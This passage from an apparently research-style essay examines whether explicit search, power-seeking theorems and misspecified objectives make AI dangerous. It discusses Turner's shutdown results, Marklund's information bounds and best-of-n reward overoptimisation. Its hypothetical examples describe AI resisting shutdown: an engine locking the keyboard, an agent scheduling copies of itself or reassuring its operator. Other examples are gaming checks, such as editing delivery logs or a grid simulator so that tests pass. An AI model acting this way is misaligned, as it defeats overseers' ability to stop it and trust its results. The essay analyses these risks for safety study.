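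He was blunter in an email of 6 November 2021 about AI that does alignment research better than people. He wrote that such systems are dangerous because of "the lethally powerful work they are doing", not because of any particular way of doing it. This sounds like the capability claim, but two months earlier he had told Ngo that a strong enough search is itself dangerous. The two statements are consistent if he believes that only some form of search, at runtime or in training, can do work that powerful. In that case, he disagrees with the capability camp about which kinds of system can do the work. The chess networks are evidence against a narrow answer, since they do much of a search engine's work without its look-ahead.

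However, what produces a system's capability may still determine what sort of work the system does. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical post about standard accounts of how AI might seize power, describes a rat that has learned to walk three steps to a lever. The post calls the rat behaviourally flexible if it walks six steps when the lever is farther away and finds its way around obstacles. It predicts that AI systems will be flexible in this way too, but argues that the standard takeover stories also require a system to form lasting preferences about the world beyond its current task and to plan to satisfy them. If that is right, the capability camp needs to explain how great skill at assigned tasks could lead to catastrophe without such planning.

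### Search that people can read

Some researchers think explicit search would make AI safer. LeCun proposes "objective-driven AI", in which the planner's objectives would include guardrails that training could not change. He argues that it would be controllable because it could do only what its objectives allowed. Developers of a language model, by contrast, have to train good behaviour into it example by example, and some unforeseen prompt may always get past the training.

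The burning-building story is a reply to this proposal. The user could read the device's objective, since he had set it himself, and the device still killed his mother. A readable objective shows what counts as success, but not which plan will score best.

The guardrails also have to be expressed in terms the world model can use. A penalty for swinging a knife near people is fairly easy to write, but a penalty for manipulating people requires something that can recognise manipulation in a forecast, probably another trained network. The guardrail would miss any manipulative plan that the network failed to recognise, and a strong search is good at finding such plans. LeCun's design would help most with harms that developers can describe in advance.

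Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, make a related argument about existing systems. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. In one experiment, Park and colleagues placed such agents in a simulated town called Smallville.

Sam Moore started a day with the goal of running in a local election. He spent it asking the town's other residents for their votes, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances. Anyone who opened his files could have read his goal and plan.

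Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this design avoids three problems:

- **A badly written reward.** Researchers once rewarded a robot for the height of a red Lego brick's underside, hoping it would stack the brick on a blue one. It flipped the red brick over instead. A language agent would get the instruction in English, and its model would know that flipping the brick doesn't count.
- **The wrong lesson from training.** In another experiment, a program that had trained with many chests and few keys went on to collect keys for their own sake when keys were plentiful. A language agent told that keys are for opening chests would stop when it had enough.
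- **Unreadable reasoning.** People can inspect the agent's stored plans, and a weaker AI could screen them for danger.

They apply this to Carlsmith's estimate of the risk that people permanently lose control of advanced AI. He multiplied four probabilities, 0.4, 0.65, 0.4 and 0.95, to get about 10%. If language agents cut the first and third by a factor of ten and halve the second, the result is 0.05%. If they halve the first and third and cut the second by a quarter, the result is 1.9%. The two authors chose these reductions as illustrations and did not measure them, and the two results differ by a factor of nearly 40.

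One worry is that the underlying language model could have its own aims. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that nobody tells the model its answers steer an agent, and that it could pursue a long plan only by leaving notes in files that people can read. Whether this holds depends on how developers build the agent. A developer may well tell the model that it is operating a computer, and a model with access to the agent's files could work that out itself.

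Giving a model instructions in plain English doesn't guarantee that it will follow them either, as Claude Sonnet 3.7's made-up article summary showed. Training that rewards results can teach a model to exploit the scoring even if the instructions are clear.

The written reasoning may also be incomplete. In an experiment by Turpin and colleagues, a hint in the prompt swayed older language models' answers, but the reasons the models gave never mentioned it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that an agent's prompts would not contain such hints, and that they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. This gives limited reassurance about later models, which were trained differently.

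Still, supervisors can check a written plan. If developers train a network to copy a language agent's actions but not its written plans, the network may behave the same way without leaving a plan to check. Removing explicit search could then make a system harder to supervise without making it less dangerous.

### What search adds to a fixed policy

Search can produce a new plan when something blocks the old one. A policy can handle many unfamiliar situations, as the DeepMind transformer did with chess positions it had never seen, but those positions followed the familiar rules. If a tournament counted stalemate as a win, a search program given the new rule could immediately find stalemates within its search range, but a fixed policy would keep avoiding them until someone retrained it. By the same reasoning, a policy that had learned one way around a safety measure might fail when its operators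 changed the measure, while a planner could look for another way.

Search also gets stronger with more computation. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero's playing strength rose with thinking time, and faster than Stockfish's. A simple policy does the same amount of calculation for each move, so improving it usually requires more training or a larger network. Yudkowsky's remark about running MuZero at greater depth matters for safety because an operator could test a system at one setting and then make it much more capable without changing the network.

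Finally, people can aim a search at a new goal by changing its objective. The van's dispatcher could add a penalty for driving past schools and get a new route at once, whereas a policy that had only learned the old route would need retraining. This advantage is smaller for AlphaZero, because its network has learned to estimate the chance of winning and would be a poor guide to any other goal. It is smaller still when search is compared with a language model, because a policy trained on many kinds of instruction can take a new goal from its prompt. The ability to change goals also helps whoever controls the system, whether a thief or an operator correcting a mistake.

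The strong form of the search claim fits this evidence poorly. Nobody has shown a copied policy causing a catastrophe, but the chess results give no reason to think harmful strategies would be impossible to copy. Defenders of the claim could count training, or look-ahead hidden inside a network, as search. That would make the claim harder to refute, but it would also mean that developers could not make a system safe just by leaving out a planning program.

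The moderate form could still be true. That depends on two questions that evidence from chess can't settle: how often the most dangerous situations call for a new plan, and how well broadly trained policies handle those situations.

The weak form has the best support. Part of what search adds is capability, which the other camp already counts as dangerous. But two systems can score equally on every test run at a single setting and still differ in what they could do afterwards, if one of them can use ten times the computing power or replan when its operators try to stop it.

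## What mathematical results on power-seeking and misspecified objectives prove

Wentworth and Bensinger relied on intuition when they judged how many effective plans are harmful. Several researchers have tried to improve on intuition by proving theorems about simplified worlds, in which they can list every state and an agent always follows the best policy for its reward. The proofs are sound, but people often draw conclusions from them that depend on further assumptions.

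### Why most goals favour staying switched on

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) work with Markov decision processes. Each has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities that each action will move the agent from one state to another. A reward function assigns every state a number, which the agent collects for each step it spends there. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count. The agent can always see which state it is in, and its policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy would earn more.

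A robot vacuum has three possible states: kitchen, hall and off. From either room it can stay, move to the other room or switch itself off, and once off it stays off. It starts in the kitchen, and the states carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Since the vacuum can reach any state in one step, its best policy is to go to the state worth 3 and stay there.

| Kitchen | Hall | Off | Where the best policy ends |
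|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Off |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Off |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Hall |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Hall |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Kitchen |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Kitchen |

The vacuum stays on in four of the six cases. Turner and colleagues call these six ways of assigning the same numbers an orbit. When they write that something holds for "most" reward functions, they mean that in every orbit it holds for at least as many reward functions as the opposite does.

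Their result on shutdown concerns an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. Let x be a state where the agent could stay forever, and suppose it could also stay forever in at least one other state. Then for every reward function R with orbit O(R):

$$\#\{R' \in O(R) : \text{no best policy ends in } x\} \;\ge\; \#\{R' \in O(R) : \text{every best policy ends in } x\}$$

For the vacuum, with x as the off state, this inequality is 4 ≥ 2. The proof starts with any assignment of rewards that makes off the best state and swaps the rewards of off and hall, which makes the hall the best state. Each case that favours off therefore corresponds to a different case that favours the hall, so the cases favouring off can never outnumber those favouring the hall.

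The same count is 4 to 2 against the kitchen, since it is also only one state among three. Shutdown is different because the agent cannot leave it. An agent that will end up in the hall can pass through the kitchen, but it must never enter the off state. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man. Dying leads to a single frozen "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible futures. Most reward functions therefore make it best to avoid immediate death, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

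They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here V* is the largest discounted reward the agent can collect from state s under reward function R, and the formula averages over a range of reward functions. It subtracts R(s) because the agent doesn't control where it starts. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the kitchen has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

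A further theorem covers forks in the road. Write F(a) for the set of futures open to the agent after action a. If the two branches are separate, then at every discount rate:

$$F(a) \text{ contains a copy of } F(a') \;\Rightarrow\; P(a \text{ is optimal}) \;\ge_{\text{most}}\; P(a' \text{ is optimal})$$

A "copy" means the same set of futures with some states renamed in pairs. Under most reward functions, the better branch is the one that offers everything the other does and possibly more. Taking that branch also tends to lead to more power. This tendency need not be sinister. For example, the theorem implies that a robot crossing a room tends not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it would remove options. Turner and colleagues also give an example in which gaining power requires a detour that is not optimal under most reward functions.

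The theorems do not prove that optimal policies tend to gather resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to do so at other agents' expense, but say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power takes it from others.

The theorems also apply whether a program acts from search or from habit. An optimal policy here is only a table of what to do in each state, such as "in the kitchen, go to the hall; in the hall, stay". A program could work out this table by comparing outcomes or learn it by repetition.

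### Taking resources from regions an agent cares little about

An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) represents resources explicitly. The philosopher David Thorstad describes and criticises it in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). The model divides the universe into separate regions. The agent assigns a utility to the state of each region, moves resources between regions, and maximises total utility over a fixed number of steps. A "cheap lunch" is a way of acting in a region that returns at least the resources the agent put in and sometimes more.

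Let c be the difference in utility between the best and worst states of region r. Let π be the best strategy that draws nothing new from r, and let π⁺ be the same strategy with a cheap lunch in r added. Then:

$$U(\pi^{+}) > U(\pi) + c \;\Rightarrow\; \text{every optimal strategy draws new resources from } r$$

If the state of the human region matters to the agent by at most 10 units, and the region's resources would add 25 units elsewhere, the agent takes them. This result is closer than the shutdown theorem to the claim that effective plans gain resources. However, the conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that the agent cares little about people. Thorstad compares this to how little he cares about the welfare of the coffee beans he grinds every morning. He also notes that the designers presumably choose how much weight each region gets. If they give the human region a large weight,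 then in the same model, the agent will bring resources into it.

### Agents that do not choose well

Real AI systems are rarely optimal, even when they outperform people. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) therefore drops the assumption that decision-makers are optimal and assumes only that they are retargetable, meaning that someone can redirect them toward different outcomes by changing a parameter. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes this step as translating the theory from optimal policies to learned, real-world ones.

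Write f(A | θ) for the chance that a decision-maker with parameter θ brings about an outcome in the set A. For the vacuum, θ is the list of three rewards, A contains only the off state, and B contains the two rooms. Suppose there are n ways of swapping states that each turn any parameter favouring A into one favouring B, and that no two of them produce the same result. Then in every orbit:

$$\#\{\theta' : f(B \mid \theta') > f(A \mid \theta')\} \;\ge\; n \cdot \#\{\theta' : f(A \mid \theta') > f(B \mid \theta')\}$$

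We can swap the off state's reward with the kitchen's or the hall's, so n is 2 and the count is 4 ≥ 2 × 2. The tendency is stronger when the vacuum has more places to go. In one small environment, the earlier theorem guaranteed only that at least half of each orbit favours avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli prove that at least three-quarters does. They suggest that dying immediately would be best for Pac-Man under perhaps one reward function in a million.

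This holds even if the agent chooses badly. A badly wired vacuum that heads for the state with the lowest reward also ends up in one of the rooms in four cases out of six, since the lowest number is in the off column only twice. But a vacuum that switches itself off whatever the numbers are is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

This weakens the link between power-seeking and search. A system that searches over outcomes is retargetable because an operator can give the search a new objective, but training can also make a system retargetable. If θ is the reward used in training and the outcome is what the finished network does, the training process can count as a retargetable decision-maker, even if the network doesn't compare outcomes when it runs. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that large-scale reinforcement learning will produce power-seeking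 policies for most settings of the reward.

The wider theorem is also less informative about danger. The badly wired vacuum tends to stay on, but it can't stop someone from unplugging it. The theorem describes which outcomes a system tends toward, while the capability claim is about how much a system can achieve against resistance.

### How much information a safe objective needs

In the theorems about orbits, nobody is trying to choose a good goal. Marklund and colleagues put a designer into the model and ask how much that designer would have to communicate. Their model has these parts:

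- **An outcome** is a complete record of what happens.
- **The environment** gives the probability of each outcome under each policy. The agent knows it when choosing a policy, but the designer's objective contains no information about it beyond what follows from the designer's own preferences.
- **The true reward**, r\*, scores outcomes between −1 and 1 according to what the designer really wants.
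- **The proxy reward**, r̂, is the designer's proxy objective, and the agent maximises its average.

Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its designer rewards it for keeping outages few and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

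Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe using two baselines. The contemporary value, V₀, is the highest average true reward a policy can earn if it is chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value, V̄, comes from using full knowledge of the environment to optimise for a goal unrelated to the designer's wishes. A superintelligent robot with a random reward function might make the world unrecognisable. They are concerned with cases where V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is much higher.

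The safety threshold, V†, lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, where σ̄ measures how much the true reward varies when the agent pursues the unrelated goal. Any average result below V† counts as catastrophic. This definition of catastrophe does not involve deception, resources or loss of control.

The main theorem makes two strong assumptions. The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and they are also independent of what the agent is able to bring about. If the agent's average true reward is at least V†, then:

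$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

The left side is the number of bits of information that the proxy carries about the true reward. On the right, p is a capable agent's average chance of success, across possible environments, when it aims for the most attainable outcome. The other factor measures how different two biased coins are, one landing heads with probability V† and the other with probability V̄ + σ̄/2. It grows as the second probability approaches zero.

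Suppose V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001. The coin factor is then about 4 bits. If the agent has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of bringing about any particular outcome, a safe proxy must carry at least 4 billion bits, or about 500 megabytes.

The division by p is needed because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. If all outcomes are sorted into a billion groups and the agent will be able to reach only one group, a proxy that identifies a safe outcome in a single group will almost certainly be no help, so it has to identify safe outcomes across the groups.

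Marklund and colleagues expect much larger totals in practice. They guess that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a sufficient contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the coin factor depends on how many bits it takes to identify any safe outcome, which could be far fewer than it takes to describe one exactly. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, identifying a safe one takes about 10 bits. The designer therefore has to supply a prohibitive amount of information only if safe outcomes are extremely rare, or if each is very unlikely to be attainable.

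The independence assumption is the weakest part of the model. Under it, someone who learns that one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known clusters. Every outcome in a cluster has the same true reward, but different clusters are still independent. The inequality has the same form, except that p is now the chance of reaching a cluster.

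They argue that p could still be tiny. In a world without chance, a cluster is no easier to reach than a single outcome if all its outcomes are attainable or unattainable together. But a cluster might be as broad as "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt". If a capable agent could nearly always reach such a cluster, p would be close to 1, and the bound in the example would fall from 4 billion bits to about 4 bits. The size of the bound therefore depends on how well a system can generalise from the examples of good and bad outcomes it has seen.

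### The benefit of weaker optimisation

Marklund and colleagues also show that a very imperfect proxy can be useful if the agent does not optimise it too hard. This theorem assumes a finite number of policies and outcomes. The agent no longer takes the single best policy. It chooses a probability distribution P over policies, which earns proxy reward but pays a penalty for moving away from P₀, a random choice among the best uninformed policies:

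$$\hat P_\lambda \in \arg\max_P \Big(\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim P}\Big[\sum_o \rho^*(o \mid \pi)\,\hat r(o)\Big] - d_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0)\Big)$$

Here ρ\* is the true environment, and λ is the optimisation pressure. For any information budget K above zero, there is a proxy within the budget and a positive λ such that

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \le K \quad\text{and}\quad \hat V_\lambda > V_0$$

where V̂ is the resulting average true reward. The only further condition is that some of the best uninformed policies occasionally turn out better than others. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law. Developers already use similar limits when they keep a language model close to its pretrained version during reinforcement learning, or stop training early.

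The law guarantees some improvement, but it may be small. To prove the law, Marklund and colleagues model the proxy as a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus random noise, and show that the first slight increase in pressure raises the average true reward. The proof does not show how far an operator can safely increase the pressure. Errors in real proxies may also be systematic rather than random, as when the grid designer failed to score the safety thresholds.

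Both theorems are about how strongly something optimises the proxy, and neither specifies whether this happens in training or at runtime. A program that searches at runtime with an accurate world model would fit the main theorem, because it chooses a policy using knowledge of the environment that the designer did not have. Marklund and colleagues point out that developers often stop training early and then deploy a system that no longer learns. Such a system does not explicitly optimise an objective over outcomes once it is in use, and Marklund and colleagues leave to future work when it is safe. They also leave open what happens if the designer keeps correcting the proxy as the agent acts.

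### Objections from philosophers

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help with most goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. His main objection to the power-seeking theorems of Turner and colleagues is that an argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, which the theorems don't prove. Turner and colleagues define power only as being well placed to achieve one's goals, which would be just as useful to an agent that wanted to save the whales.

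According to Thorstad, J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds that if we assume little about how designers build an agent, it will tend to preserve its options and current goals and leave less to chance, but that this result does not extend to pursuing power in general. Gallow also argues that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer other agents to interact with. An agent that tends to keep its options open may also not try to make them as secure as possible. For example, it might decline to switch itself off without taking over the power station to stop anyone else from switching it off.

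Thorstad also proposes an easy way around the shutdown theorem, which is to replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Each state is linked to something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the vacuum had its two rooms and 98 states in Dreamland, the highest reward would fall inside Dreamland in 98% of the ways of distributing 100 different rewards. Most reward functions would then lead the vacuum to enter Dreamland and stay there.

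If defenders of the theorem accept this, engineers have an easy fix. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much alike, they are no longer giving every arrangement of the rewards equal weight, which the case against shutdown depended on. This objection is strong because it shows that the count depends on how finely someone happens to divide the world into states.

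Another difficulty is that agents act on the rewards they have, not on rearranged versions of them. If the vacuum's designer gives the off state a reward of 3, it switches off, and the four cases in which it would have stayed on matter only if training could easily have produced one of them instead. Thorstad imagines someone who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most rearrangements of that person's moral values would favour harming her, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to do so.

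Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this, noting that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others in practice because AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to find a reward function that does not encourage bad power-seeking. Thorstad answers that this difficulty has to be argued for, and the shutdown theorem does not establish it. Marklund and colleagues come closer to establishing it, since they calculate how much a designer would have to convey, but their result depends on assuming that the agent cannot generalise between clusters of outcomes.

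Thorstad doubts that assumptions of this kind suit advanced systems. He thinks the models he criticises treat an agent as wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to represent the reasons against doing so. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and he offers its refusal on moral grounds as evidence of moral understanding. The refusal is some evidence that a system could recognise harms its designer forgot to list, but it is weak evidence about what the system would do under pressure to score well, as Claude Sonnet 3.7's made-up summary showed.

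### Which premises the theorems support

The theorems partly support the premise that effective plans gain resources, deceive people or prevent interference. Turner and colleagues show that, under their way of counting goals, many goals favour keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that an agent takes resources from people if it cares little enough about them. None of the theorems shows that deception is common among effective plans. Turner and colleagues also fix the environment and vary the goal, whereas Wentworth fixed one goal, curing cancer, and considered all the plans for reaching it. So proving that most goals favour staying switched on does not show that most ways of curing cancer are harmful.

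Marklund and colleagues prove a conditional result about the premise that objectives leave out most of what people care about. If the values of different outcomes are mostly unrelated, and the agent is unlikely to be able to reach any particular outcome or cluster of outcomes, then a safe objective needs a great deal of information. The result depends heavily on the values being unrelated, because values with no pattern take a lot of information to describe. Under the same conditions, the theorem supports the argument's conclusion that strong enough optimisation leads to harm, though the harm need not involve seizing power.

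The theorems assume that something can find the rare plans that reach hard goals. Most of them start with an agent that has an optimal policy, ignoring the computation needed to find it, and Turner and Tadepalli's version takes the decision-maker as given. The theorems therefore cannot show that runtime search is more dangerous than training that arrives at the same policy. Showing this would require a model of how systems find their plans, including how much computation they use and how each system performs when circumstances change.

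## How search power, the world model and the scope of the objective each add danger

The word "search" often covers three things that can vary separately. Search power is the number of candidates a system compares before it acts. The world model limits which effects the system can predict, and so which plans it can choose for their effects. The scope of the objective is how much of the world the objective scores, and how far into the future. A chess engine compares millions of positions, but its world model contains only a board and its objective covers only one game. The manager of a power station may compare three options using a world model that includes people, money and the law, in pursuit of goals that extend over years.

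The power-seeking theorems don't separate these factors, but a small calculation can.

### One exploit in a thousand

Suppose the delivery company plans its routes with a program that draws candidate plans for the day at random, predicts the result of each and carries out the best. Its objective is to minimize the late minutes recorded in the company's delivery log. One plan in 1,000 includes a step that edits the log so that every parcel appears on time. This exploit outscores every plan that doesn't edit the log, because traffic always makes some parcels late.

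The program picks the exploit whenever at least one of its n candidates contains it. Each candidate is honest with probability 0.999, so:

$$P(\text{exploit}) = 1 - 0.999^n$$

| Candidates compared | Chance of picking the exploit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The program has the same objective and world model in every row, so more search is enough to turn a rare accident into the usual result.

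If the world model covers roads, vans and parcels but not the company's computers, the program can't form a plan that edits the log, so the chance of it choosing one is zero however many candidates it compares. Changing the objective instead has almost the same effect. If the program scores plans by when customers sign for their parcels, editing the log takes effort and gains nothing. The program would then choose a plan that edits the log only if every candidate did so, which has a chance of one in 10^30 with ten candidates.

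Search power therefore multiplies a danger that has another source. When the chance of picking the exploit is small, it is roughly n, the number of plans compared, times the exploit's frequency among the candidates. If one plan in a million edits the log, comparing 1,000 plans gives a 0.1% chance of picking one that does. Real search programs may be more likely to pick an exploit, because they use early scores to decide where to look next and can find one faster than random draws would.

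A policy that accurately copies the choices made at n = 1,000 picks the exploit 63% of the time without searching. Developers have a reason to train such policies, because drawing many samples for every answer takes a lot of compute. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) and *BOND* (2024) both describe ways to train a language model to imitate the best of its own n answers.

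The period the objective covers also matters. Suppose the program has no access to the log. Getting access would add 40 late minutes on the first day and then hide 10 late minutes on each later day. If the objective scores only a single day, the program rejects this plan at any n. Over five days the plan breaks even, and over 30 days it gains 250 minutes. A longer period makes plans with an initial loss worthwhile, and gaining money, access or allies usually involves such a loss.

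Scoring more of the world can make a system more or less dangerous. If the objective covers 50 vans instead of one, an exploit that takes a lot of effort is more likely to be worth it. But adding accidents and false records to the objective also scores more of the world, and that would rule out plans that are acceptable when only late minutes count.

### The chess engine and the off switch

A chess engine does nothing to stop its user from closing the program in the middle of a winning game. Its world model contains only positions and legal moves, so no sequence of moves it examines includes the program being closed or any way to prevent that. Searching twice as deep would not change this, because it would only make the sequences longer.

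An engine could resist being stopped only if its programmers added a state in which the program has stopped, an estimate of how likely that is, and an action that makes it less likely. The objective would also have to score stopping as worse than playing on. Suppose the engine wins 80% of the games it finishes, there is a 10% chance that the user closes the program first, and the objective counts a closed game as a loss. The engine's chance of winning is then 72%. If it could use a move to lock the keyboard, and losing that move lowered its chance of winning to 78%, even a very shallow search would choose the lock. If the objective averaged over finished games only, the engine would compare 80% with 78% and would not lock the keyboard.

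Nobody has to program in a survival goal, because the objective of winning leads to the lock once the world model, the available actions and the scoring allow it.

A programmer could subtract points for locking the keyboard, which works if the engine has one clearly labelled action for doing so. An AI agent that writes text and computer commands could affect its own shutdown in many ways, such as by scheduling a copy of itself to run or sending its operator a reassuring message. Penalising a single action would not be enough, so the programmer would need a way to recognise all such actions by their effects.

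Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* uses the example of resisting shutdown to explain strategic awareness. A strategically aware system could predict the results of resisting shutdown as accurately as a person could, and would plan using the same model of the world that it used to make the prediction. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about computers and off switches, so many of them can probably make this prediction. But a given system may not use this knowledge when it chooses actions, and its objective may not give it a reason to.

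Carlsmith doubts that self-driving cars meet this condition, even though they act in the physical world. As he understands it, they combine route planning on a sparse map with short-term predictions of traffic. Such a car can injure people, but its model doesn't represent what the car would gain by stopping its owner from switching it off.

### Errors in the world model

If the world model leaves something out, the search can't plan exploits that depend on it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on training methods, points out that an AI trained in a simulator has no incentive to use real-world features that the simulator lacks. But if the model gets something wrong, the search may choose a plan that works only in the model.

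Suppose the delivery program's map still shows a bridge as open, though it closed last week. One route in 1,000 crosses the bridge, and on the map that route looks faster than any other. A program that compares ten routes sends the van to the closed bridge about 1% of the time, while a program that compares 1,000 does so 63% of the time. A stronger search is more likely to find the route that depends on the map's error, and the program can't distinguish that route from a real shortcut.

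Small random errors have a milder effect. Suppose every route takes 60 minutes, but the model's predictions vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. On average, the best-looking of ten routes has a predicted time of about 55 minutes, and the best-looking of 1,000 about 50. The search picks the route whose time the model underestimates most, and the van still takes 60 minutes.

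If the routes really do differ, part of the predicted saving is genuine. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how much for a proxy score that equals the true score plus independent noise. When both are normally distributed, the share of the apparent gain that is real is:

$$\frac{\text{variance of the true score}}{\text{variance of the true score} + \text{variance of the noise}}$$

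If the routes vary as much as the errors do, half the predicted saving is real. More search then still helps, but by less than predicted. More search can make results worse only if the errors follow some other pattern, such as being larger for unusual candidates.

Errors in the world model usually make a system fail at its own objective. For example, a program with an inaccurate model of its operators might try to deceive them and get caught. But errors can also defeat safeguards that depend on the model's predictions. If a rule blocks every plan predicted to injure someone, a strong search may find a high-scoring plan that is wrongly predicted to be safe. Replanning after each step helps when a mistake is reversible, as when a driver reports a closed bridge and gets a new route. A better world model would rule out plans that rely on nonexistent shortcuts, but it could also reveal real exploits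 that a cruder model missed.

### Selecting harder against a learned reward

Researchers have measured the effect of search power most directly with best-of-n selection. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, a second network called a reward model scores them, and the program outputs the answer with the highest score. The reward model has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers, so its score is a proxy objective. Raising n strengthens the search without changing either network. Best-of-n is runtime search, but it is only weakly consequentialist, because the reward model usually rates the text itself rather than its consequences.

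Human ratings are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, selected answers with the smaller models, and checked the results against the gold score. To measure how far selection moves the answers away from what the base model would normally write, they used a formula for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

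$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The divergence is 1.4 at n = 10, 3.6 at 100, 5.9 at 1,000 and 10 at 60,000. Each tenfold increase in sampling adds only a little over 2. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula gives an upper limit, and the true divergence can be lower. For example, if a model gives only two answers, equally often, the divergence can't exceed 0.69 however many samples the program draws.

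Writing d for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed this curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score rises until d reaches α/2β, then falls, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. If the peak came at n = 100, the gain would disappear at about n = 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

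They also trained language models against the same kind of reward model with reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. This moved the models much further from their starting point for a given improvement, and the gold score peaked somewhat higher. But the proxy and gold scores looked similarly related under both methods. Optimising too hard did damage during training as well as at runtime, which is evidence that runtime search is not the only source of the problem.

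The results on language model size support the capability claim less. A model with 6 billion parameters gave better answers than one with 1.2 billion, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same, so greater skill at writing answers did not make it exploit the reward model more. However, Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes and warn that the pattern may not hold once models are capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

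Later work studied this decline directly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a fall in the true reward once selection passes a certain strength, while the proxy reward and the divergence keep rising. A proof in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses the same kind of calculation as the delivery example. If the base model gives a particular answer with probability of at least 3/n, then n samples will include it more than 95% of the time. In the proof's unfavourable case, the guaranteed loss grows with the reward model's error times the square root of n, so quadrupling the number of samples doubles the loss.

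Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested selection on questions with known answers. A small Llama model wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a publicly available reward model chose among them. They also trained another network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. Its prediction errors are larger for unusual answers, so they can serve as a penalty. The table compares choosing by the reward model with choosing by this "caution" measure alone:

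| Test | Reward model, peak accuracy | Reward model, 512 answers | Caution only, peak accuracy | Caution only, 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

Both methods compared the same number of answers, but on BigBench-Hard the reward model lost nearly all its accuracy, while the caution measure lost almost none. The damage from stronger search therefore depended on the scoring rule. Subtracting the caution measure from the reward model's score gave the best results on GSM8K, but accuracy on BigBench-Hard still fell from 18.5% to 11%. A rule that favours typical answers may also reject an excellent but unusual one.

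Better data can make a reward model withstand more selection, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and let them choose among as many as 8,192 answers. In their mathematical model, the average improvement Δ can't exceed this limit:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

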